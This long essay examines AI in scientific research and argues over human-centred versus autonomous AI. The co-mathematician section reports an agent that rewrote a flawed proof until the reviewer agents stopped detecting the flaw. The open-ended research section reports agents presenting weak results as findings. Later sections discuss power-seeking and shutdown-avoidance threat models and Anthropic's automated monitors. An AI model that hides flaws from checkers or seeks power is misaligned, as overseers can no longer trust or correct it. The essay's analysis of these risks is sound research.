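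AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists decide how to use the predictions. To disable an enzyme that a parasite needs, for example, researchers choose the enzyme, search its predicted shape for a pocket where a drug might fit, then make and test candidate drugs. They also decide how far to trust the prediction. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of the shape, but Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

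AlphaFold shows that a system with almost no autonomy can be very useful, but it is weaker evidence that people must do the rest of the work. It automates one step that used to take a skilled experimenter a long time, and an AI agent could use its predictions as a biologist does.

### Predicting where scientists will look

Another way to complement researchers is to work out what they are likely to miss. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a model that accounts for who knows what. A chemist who studies ferroelectricity (a kind of reversible electric polarisation) and has worked with lead titanate is more likely than other chemists to ask whether lead titanate is ferroelectric. If she then writes a paper with someone who knows sodium nitrite, she may ask whether that is ferroelectric too.

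The model represents these connections as a network of papers, authors, materials and properties. It starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, then a random author or material from that paper, then moves to another paper with that author or material, and so on. If many of these random walks connect a property to a material, scientists are likely to think of connecting them.

Sourati and Evans gave the model only papers from before 2001 and had it pick 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. By 2018, scientists had reported the predicted property in about twice as many of its picks, on average, as in the picks of a model that used only the text of papers. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 per cent of the drugs and vaccines it picked were in clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-only model. But entering a trial counted as a success whether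 or not the treatment worked, so this result mainly measures how well the model predicts what researchers will study.

The same network can steer the model away from ideas that scientists are about to have. The model scores each material for scientific plausibility and for its distance from the people who study the property, and a setting called β determines how much distance counts. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the total score is (1 − β) × plausibility + β × distance:

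| Material | Plausibility | Distance from researchers | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

At β = 0, the model recommends A, which researchers will probably find anyway. At β = 1, it recommends C, which is original but unlikely to work. In between, it recommends B, a good idea that no researcher is well placed to have. Sourati and Evans found the best balance at a β of about 0.2 to 0.3. In the cases they examined, some of these "alien" suggestions scored higher on average than the discoveries scientists had actually published.

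Those scores came from simulations, formulas and protein databases, and were available for fewer than half of the properties. Nobody had made the materials or given the drugs to patients. The model also considers only pairs of a material and a property, which leaves out most of the questions scientists ask. In an earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) asked whether imitating people is the best investment when the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. Having so many is a good reason to build machines that think differently from people, but it doesn't settle who should follow up the machines' suggestions, since an autonomous laboratory could test them too.

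### More papers on fewer subjects

Most AI in science seems to draw researchers towards topics that many others already study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study, which Evans co-wrote, in 2026. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total, from their titles and abstracts. Its labels matched those of human experts fairly well, scoring 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

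Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years instead of 8.7. This may be because ambitious scientists are quicker to adopt AI. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

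To measure the range of subjects, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then drew batches of papers with and without AI and measured how widely each batch spread. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller, which doesn't mean that 4.63 per cent of subjects have disappeared. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same thing without engaging with each other's work.

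The most likely cause of this narrowing is that AI is most useful where there is already a lot of data, which makes well-studied subjects more attractive than questions about, say, how life began. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel as well as more cited, depending on how researchers use it. This is compatible with the narrowing, because each paper can contain something new while the papers together cover a narrower range of topics.

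Most of the period came before AI agents, and scientists chose the subjects and tools throughout. The research narrowed anyway, because what helps a career may not help the field. Keeping scientists in control is therefore not enough to keep science broad. Funders might do more by paying people to collect data on neglected subjects.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out how a large group could do mathematical research with machines. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe how more than fifty contributors, some without graduate training in mathematics, did the work.

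The project studied laws about operations that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. The commutative law, for example, requires *x* combined with *y* to equal *y* combined with *x*, while under the associative law the grouping doesn't matter. An operation can obey the first law without obeying the second. The average of two numbers is the same in either order, but averaging 0 with 0 and then with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws of this kind and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first law guarantees the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

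Volunteers looked for methods that would settle many questions at once, claimed tasks on a shared website and wrote explanations for one another. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules, then settled huge numbers of cases quickly. Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, checked the contributions. About 600,000 results needed their own formal proof, and the rest followed from those. For example, if law A guarantees law B and B guarantees law C, then A guarantees C.

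Traditional collaborations depend on people who know one another and read one another's work. With Lean, collaborators could accept a proof from a stranger or a program without trusting either. But Lean can't verify that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, so people still had to check that themselves.

By April 2025 the project had settled all 22 million questions and found about 37 per cent of the guarantees to be true. A computer could settle many of them in almost no time, but the hardest took several months of human ingenuity and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. Contributors also asked the same questions about finite collections only, and answered all but two, which are mirror images of each other.

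This is one of the clearest successes for collective intelligence in science, though it owed little to language models. Some participants had hoped these models would write many of the proofs, but older theorem provers did that much better, and language models mainly helped with software for displaying results. The models of late 2026 are far stronger and might need less help. The questions also suited a crowd unusually well because they were easy to divide up, varied in difficulty and had answers that a machine could check.

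### A mathematician with a team of agents

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician gives one mathematician a team of AI agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) say in *AI co-mathematician* that they designed it to assist mathematicians, not to succeed independently of them. The user agrees goals with a coordinating agent, which assigns the work to other agents that search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents criticise the results. The user can step in at any time, and margin notes in the working paper show where each claim came from.

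Marc Lackenby, one of the early users, asked the system about an open problem in group theory, the study of symmetry. Mathematicians can describe a finite group by a list of rules. The problem was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one rule makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, but one of its reviewer agents found a gap in it. Lackenby read the failed proof, saw that its strategy was clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up the complete argument, which shows that every finite group has such a description, and Lackenby made the result more general.

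In this case the person sped up the work, because the agents had stopped at a gap that he could fill. Another user, Semon Rezchikov, said the system had helped him abandon an unpromising idea on which he could easily have spent a week. But Zheng and colleagues chose these examples, and they report that other users found the tool less effective. They didn't compare mathematicians who had the tool with similar ones who didn't.

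The system can also run alone. In that mode it solved 48 per cent of a set of very hard problems, a record at the time, while the model it runs on solved 19 per cent. Its agents can work for hours without a person, so the co-mathematician is an autonomous system inside a project that a person directs. Zheng and colleagues find that the agents have far worse judgement than a mathematician when something unexpected happens. Sometimes an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument kept rewriting it until the reviewer agents no longer detected the flaw.

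### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. Most results used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

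If most of these results are right, autonomous AI has done more in one release than the co-mathematician's users reported in total. But Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a wrong plus or minus sign, and revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in its own audit, but a later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

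About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge what it can do. If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced publishable answers to about 9 per cent of the problems it tried.

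A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or that anyone needed it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant. Lean had verified only one of those seven. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

OpenAI had taken more care with ten results in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a company statement that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean proof for each. Finding the ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. Having people help write up the results therefore didn't prevent fast discovery, though it would be harder to do for hundreds of results at once.

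### Research without an answer to check

Agents did much worse at a kind of research where no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

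The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They left more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

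The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the first agent's software was probably not the main problem.

AI-written papers have passed blind peer review elsewhere, including one at a leading language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this evidence because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

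### Who made the discovery

All these comparisons assume that we can tell what the machine contributed. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped discover" could mean that Claude supplied a step the group was missing, or that it repeated what the group already knew more confidently.

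A similar dispute arose after OpenAI announced that month that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

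The credit for Lackenby's result is easier to divide because the system kept a record. A reviewer agent suggested the method, another agent wrote the flawed proof, and Lackenby repaired it. Such records are a practical argument for Shneiderman's audit trails. But even a perfect record can't show whether Lackenby would have solved the problem alone, or whether the agents would have found the repair with another day.

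### When people are the bottleneck

Supporters of autonomous research argue that people will increasingly slow it down. Their argument is most convincing where machines produce work faster than people can check it. If one expert needed three days to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take 2,166 days, or nearly ten working years. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem on a smaller scale, where a system can write a twenty-page proof in minutes but an expert needs days to verify it.

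A proof checker removes much of this delay. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one. Lean accepts only valid steps, whereas the co-mathematician's AI reviewers sometimes let flaws through. High accuracy alone is not enough. In the Equational Theories Project, a small neural network predicted the answers with 99.7 per cent accuracy. At that rate, about 66,000 of the 22 million answers would be wrong, and nobody could tell which ones without a proof.

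Requiring a person to approve every step would slow research for little benefit where a program can check the results. The best examples are mathematics with formal proofs and computer code that has to meet a precise target. In such work, people can choose the questions at the start and decide at the end which answers matter, which is closer to delegation than to the continual steering Unger and Narayanan want.

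In laboratory and medical research, the delay often comes from waiting for physical and biological processes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and scientists spend one of those years choosing and designing the molecule. An AI that did this instantly would cut the total to nine years. The trials would still take time, because a disease progresses at its own speed and side effects may appear late. AI could save more time by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, and researchers could use it for that without giving up control.

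The argument that human oversight slows discovery is weakest in open-ended research, at least for now. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested weren't held up waiting for human input. They had time and money left but failed to find a use for them, so a researcher who checked in every day could well have made them faster.

### Results that nobody understands

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more but understand less. They expect scientists who rely on AI to overestimate how deeply they understand a subject. Scientists may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI, and may mistake AI for an observer with no point of view. Messeri and Crockett argue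 that these risks exist but do not measure them, although the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is what one would expect if scientists were exploring only hypotheses that suit AI.

How much scientists need to understand a result depends on how it will be used. Aspirin relieved headaches for decades before anyone knew how it worked. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds, which is enough for a chemist who needs the shape but not for a physicist who studies folding. Understanding still matters in medicine, though, because it is harder to predict whom a drug will harm when nobody knows why it works.

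In pure mathematics, understanding is much of the point. According to the Information Age article, a mathematician said that one of OpenAI's papers, on a favourite problem of his, was so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. If its proof is correct, others can still rely on the conclusion, but they can't learn a method from it that might work on other problems.

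The Equational Theories Project shows how working faster can leave researchers with less understanding. Its contributors developed a sophisticated theory about one law before a computer found simple counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for their purpose. If the computer had found the counterexamples first, the contributors wouldn't have found the theory. They also suspect that using automated provers early on made them miss some human proofs that were more interesting.

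But people can also come to understand a result after it has been proved. For another law in the same project, all the known proofs had come from computers, and the contributors rewrote one so that people could follow it. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help mathematicians interpret its results. Messeri and Crockett's argument therefore supports funding this kind of work more than it supports withholding a correct proof until somebody understands it.

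Interpreting the results will take people who have practised solving hard problems, which people usually do as junior members of research teams. Hao and colleagues found an average of 2.89 junior scientists on teams that didn't use AI and 1.99 on teams that did.

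## Would such systems be safer, and could they hold out against autonomous ones?

Keeping people in charge may be worth some delay if it makes AI much less dangerous, as Matteucci and colleagues argue it would. They present collective intelligence and human-centred AI as ways to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without the traits that could make it catastrophic. The best-known objection to such plans, which predates their 2023 paper, is that anyone who leaves out these traits will lose to a rival who keeps them.

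### Property X

Matteucci and colleagues call the dangerous traits Property X and expect them to form a linked cluster. The cluster includes agency (acting in pursuit of a goal), long-range planning, and strategic awareness (understanding who has power and how to influence events).

Suppose a company tells a very capable system to maximise the company's profits over the next ten years. If the system plans far enough ahead, it could work out that it will earn less if somebody switches it off, and more if it controls more money and computers. Nobody has to program it to seek survival or power, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Matteucci and colleagues also fear a vicious circle in which seeking power makes a system more capable, and its better understanding of the world then helps it gain more power.

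Matteucci and colleagues chart AI systems by capability and Property X. Systems high in both are dangerous, and developers would have to solve the alignment problem before building them. They compare this with electricity generation, where a country can limit the harm from carbon emissions by generating less power, switching to cleaner sources, or capturing the carbon. Solving alignment would be like perfect carbon capture, which would make dirty fuel safe to burn. Matteucci and colleagues would ideally pursue every option, but they concentrate on steering developers towards systems with little Property X, to give alignment researchers more time.

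They illustrate the idea by rating seven systems themselves:

| System | What it does | Property X | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | None to low | No agency or long-term planning, and a narrow subject |
| Facial recognition | Matches faces to identities | None to low | No agency or strategic planning |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Drives a car | None to low | Plans only a short way ahead, in one domain |
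| A simulated, evolving worm | Moves around an artificial environment | Low | Plans, but with very limited strategic awareness |
| ChatGPT (in 2023) | Answers questions | Low to medium | No agency, but might model its users' preferences |
| CICERO | Plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Medium | Plans strategically, but only in a restricted domain |
| Gato | Plays video games, captions images and moves a robot arm | High | Plans, with strategic awareness, across many domains |

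Tesla's software steers without human approval for each turn, yet it gets one of the lowest ratings. Property X is therefore narrower than autonomy in the everyday sense, and a policy against it would still allow a lot of automation. Gato gets the highest rating, although it was mediocre at many of its tasks. This is consistent with the chart, since a weak system can have a lot of Property X without being dangerous. Matteucci and colleagues expect other experts to give similar ratings, but they didn't test this.

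### What people would keep and what they would give up

Matteucci and colleagues expect tools with little Property X to speed up any task on which people have already made progress together. They list drug and materials discovery, diagnosis, public health monitoring, fusion and other clean energy, food production, space exploration and the arts. AlphaFold is evidence for some of these.

They concede losses in long-term strategic and financial planning, national security strategy, military operations in hostile environments, and autonomous scientific discovery. Researchers would also find it harder to study intelligence by building machines that have it.

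Their expectation is about people with AI tools compared with people without them, so it doesn't show that tools would do nearly as well as autonomous systems, which is what "most of the benefits" requires. The losses are also in finance and war, where rivals compete directly, so a government would have to give up Property X where it most feared that others would not. Human-centred AI may require a similar sacrifice. Shneiderman accepts a great deal of autonomy if people keep effective control, but Matteucci and colleagues think that keeping such control means, in practice, giving up systems high in Property X.

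### Limiting something nobody can measure

Under the proposed limits, a regulator would first look for signs that a system is likely to be very capable, such as the computing power, data, energy and time used to train it. Only systems that showed these signs would face closer tests for Property X, which would check, for example, whether they deceive people, plan beyond their purpose or get around their safeguards. If a system scored above a set level, its developer would have to pass further tests and keep audit logs before continuing.

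The regulator would be independent of the industry, employ technical experts, and have the power to interview staff and inspect sites. It couldn't examine everything, so Matteucci and colleagues suggest random sampling, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material. They start with national governments because these can regulate companies directly. A powerful country could also use export controls and diplomacy to influence others.

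Matteucci and colleagues admit that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They argue that a vague idea can still guide policy, and that trying out rules will reveal which tests are useful. This is a good argument for inspections and reporting, which would help researchers develop a measure, but a poor basis for a legal ceiling, because a company ordered to stop would reasonably ask what limit it had exceeded. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete is related to planning, but a model could finish a week-long task without any tendency to seek power.

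### Automated research that produces limited services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that agents add little. If he is right, a ban on powerful agents would be easier to sustain. Under his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, AI could improve very quickly without any machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler notes that AI research consists of many tasks, including designing training methods, comparing model designs, building benchmarks and developing chips. If AI can automate human tasks, it can automate these one by one, and each improvement speeds up the next. The process as a whole then improves itself without any individual system having to do so.

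This research would produce services that each do a limited job. A translation service might draw on a lot of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but its job would only be to turn one text into another. When people wanted something new, a development service would ask what they needed, suggest designs, test them and release a fixed version. Together, the services could become as general as AGI, although each would have a limited purpose.

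Drexler uses curing cancer as an example. An agent with that single goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He proposes instead that different AI systems model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, while people decide on funding and clinical trials with advice from other AI systems. Systems from separate developers could also check one another's work.

He argues that involving people need not slow everything down. Basic research, such as finding a better training algorithm, could run fast with little supervision, while people concentrated on applications, where finding out what they want is part of the job anyway. But a training method affects every product developers make with it, so a mistake in lightly supervised research could spread widely before anyone noticed it in an application.

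Drexler doesn't claim his approach would be safe by default. He writes that "no bright line" separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes people will have AI services by then that are strong enough to help control it.

### What Anthropic's figures show

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures that provide a partial test. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

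Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal records such as workplace messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from February to August is large enough that something has probably changed, but outsiders can put little weight on the exact percentage until someone independent can check it.

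Drexler was right that companies would automate research gradually and across many systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. But he expected specialised systems to make specialised products, and general agents to add little. Anthropic instead uses a general model to help build its successor, another general model that it will also sell. Much of the safety of Drexler's plan depends on keeping the system that does the research separate from the product that people use, and that separation has largely disappeared.

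The figures also show that machines now do much of the supervision. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Whether this is a sensible use of people's limited attention depends on how many serious problems the monitors miss, which the figures don't show.

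### Why tools might lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made the main argument against such plans in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It starts from a distinction that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had drawn between tools and agents. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent takes that action itself. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

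Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice, which is only a means to them. A person who approves each step also becomes a bigger obstacle as the machine improves. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from speeding up the others.

Suppose an AI takes 90 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would cut the total from 100 minutes to 90, which hardly seems worth the risk. If a better AI drafts the contract in one minute, dropping the check cuts the total from 11 minutes to one, making the process 11 times as fast. The incentive to remove the lawyer is now much stronger, even though the check takes no longer than before.

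Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. If a program can only study a fixed collection of random movements by a robot arm, it will probably never see the arm grip anything. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then became better than any person by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

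An agent's ability to hold back is less reassuring to the person who has to trust it. An employee can choose never to use the company's bank password, but that is no reason to give everyone the password. Many of Gwern's examples concern choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to learn from next. A developer could let a system make those choices and still forbid it to send an email. The argument about learning is therefore a weaker case than the economic one for letting AI act in the world.

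### How far events bear Gwern out

Companies have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Chatbots that once could only answer questions now use browsers and write, run and test code. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that laboratories are making AI more agentic because it is good business and their users want it. Businesses that build Claude into their own software already use it mostly for automation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

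The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can get.

His claim about learning has a more mixed record. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text people had already written, which is closer to how he described a tool. Developers then made the models better at code, mathematics and using other software through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. This partly fits his view, since he called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

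Companies have not removed people altogether, though. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress could stall, AI could keep making people more productive while people set the direction, or AI systems could improve themselves entirely on their own. Anthropic places itself in the second. So far competition has favoured agents over tools, but not agents without supervisors.

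### What could reduce the advantage of agents

Unreliability makes agents less attractive and so protects human involvement, but only until the agents improve. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This may be because longer tasks give it more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time, so someone who checks the work along the way adds a lot of value. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will complete about 90 per cent of those jobs, and the person adds much less.

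*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that can use its owner's bank account to buy things could also empty the account.

Damage caused by agents reduces their cost advantage only if the companies using them have to pay for it. Suppose an agent saves a company £20 a job compared with a person who works with an AI, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each job of making a mistake that costs £50,000. The expected cost of mistakes is £50 a job, so the company loses £30 a job by using the agent if it must pay for them, but gains £20 if it can leave the cost to the victims. Strict liability would therefore lead the company to keep the person. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000, the expected cost would be £5 a job, and the company would choose the agent even though it was liable. That is a reasonable outcome if money can compensate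 for the harm, which it cannot do for a catastrophe.

Buyers might also prefer collaboration for its own sake. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to it after disappointing attempts at automation. They reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that makes automation inevitable, but they call theirs a minority position. "Small but growing" could describe a handful of firms or a lasting change in demand.

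Drexler expects powerful people to want to keep their authority. He agrees with Gwern that machines will take over decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where milliseconds matter. Strategy is different because there is usually time to think. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. A government could even approve in advance a plan for a very fast response, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons.

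This is Drexler's best reply to Gwern, because choosing among options may take only minutes and cost almost nothing. But the choice means little if the person always takes the first suggestion, and people are often poor at overruling machines. Gwern warns that an AI's summary may leave out the drawback that would have mattered most to the reader.

The law could also forbid some kinds of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels. At the lowest, a program only displays a model's output. At higher levels the model controls which path a program takes, then which tools it uses, then which steps it takes and when it stops. At the highest level the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They want developers to stay below this level and keep a reliable way for people to override the system.

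"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concludes that risks to people rise as people give up control. It identifies safety as the greatest concern, because actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

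Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy. That seems too strong, because they also say that more autonomous systems can be more helpful and efficient. The line they draw at full autonomy is also hard to turn into law. Coding agents already write and run new code, often inside a restricted environment. A strict rule could ban many of them, while a lenient one would allow almost any agent whose developer had set even weak limits.

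A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism, which countries could verify, to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he claims that the pressure to adopt them will remain. A law would therefore need steady enforcement for as long as agents had an advantage.

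### A tool in a loop

Even a developer who wants to sell only tools may be unable to prevent others from turning them into agents. A short program can prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, return the result to the model and repeat until the model's output indicates that the job is finished. This loop lets an unmodified model control an agent. In Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, it distinguishes a multi-step agent from a program that requests a single answer.

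The idea that Property X belongs to a system by itself has a serious problem, because a model without agency can be made into part of an agent. Matteucci and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as having no agency, yet someone could run its underlying model in a loop and give it a web browser. A regulator who had approved the model would have approved only one part of that agent. Drexler adds that services which exchange information could together start to behave like an agent, even though nobody designed them to.

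A tool's advice could also lead people to build the agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the available resources, including the AI itself. A tool that looks for the best way to run a factory might therefore recommend putting itself in charge, even without any wish for power. A manager could refuse, but that would be difficult if the plan really was cheaper.

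Whoever writes the loop can limit the number of steps, withhold the bank password and require approval before any irreversible action. A company that rents out a model can also monitor it for forbidden uses. It can't do this once it has published the model for anyone to run, so low Property X would be much harder to preserve in open-weight models. Regulators would need to examine what people connect to a model as well as how the developer trained it.

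### Misuse

A tool that reliably does what its user wants is dangerous when that user wants to do harm. Facial recognition gets one of the lowest Property X ratings, but an oppressive government can use it to find its critics. Matteucci and colleagues recognise this and limit their argument to dangers that come from the system itself rather than from its user or setting.

Drexler expects advanced services to give criminals new abilities, although the services could also help others detect and stop criminals. He also worries about products that harm people who like using them, such as addictive games and messages that appeal to readers whether or not they are true. Human control wouldn't prevent this harm, because the customer and the company would both be getting what they asked for.

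Human-centred designers call for outside reviews, and supporters of collective intelligence call for shared decisions. Both could help prevent some misuse. For example, a city might buy fewer surveillance cameras if its residents had to approve them. But neither would stop a small group from misusing a private copy of a capable model. Avoiding Property X could therefore reduce the risk that AI escapes people's control while doing little about people who use AI against one another.

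### Losing influence through many small decisions

People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. People influence them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. For example, a shop stocks coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

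If AI replaces people's work and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Businesses may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives them another reason to use AI.

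Each step in handing decisions to AI can look harmless. If organisations handed over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions every year, people would still make 95 per cent of all decisions after one year, but only about 36 per cent after twenty. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer during this process and still lose their ability to direct the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

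Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't solve this. Every company might get exactly what it asked for while competition pushed all of them to ask for less human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Some assumptions behind gradual scenarios are open to question. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they commonly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A long pause or a technical slowdown would give people time to notice what they were losing. States also don't always neglect citizens whose work they don't depend on. Norway, for example, earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. This suggests that the protections people have before they lose their bargaining power matter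 a great deal.

Gradual disempowerment is an argument for both visions, but also a problem for them. If people keep their influence by being needed, AI that makes their skills more valuable protects that influence as well as their wages. But even AI that augments people can reduce how many of them a company needs. On the middle path that Anthropic describes, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Those 100 might understand and direct everything their machines did, which would satisfy a human-centred designer. But even at the lower figure, the other 9,900 people would have no say in the company unless they had some influence that didn't depend on their jobs.
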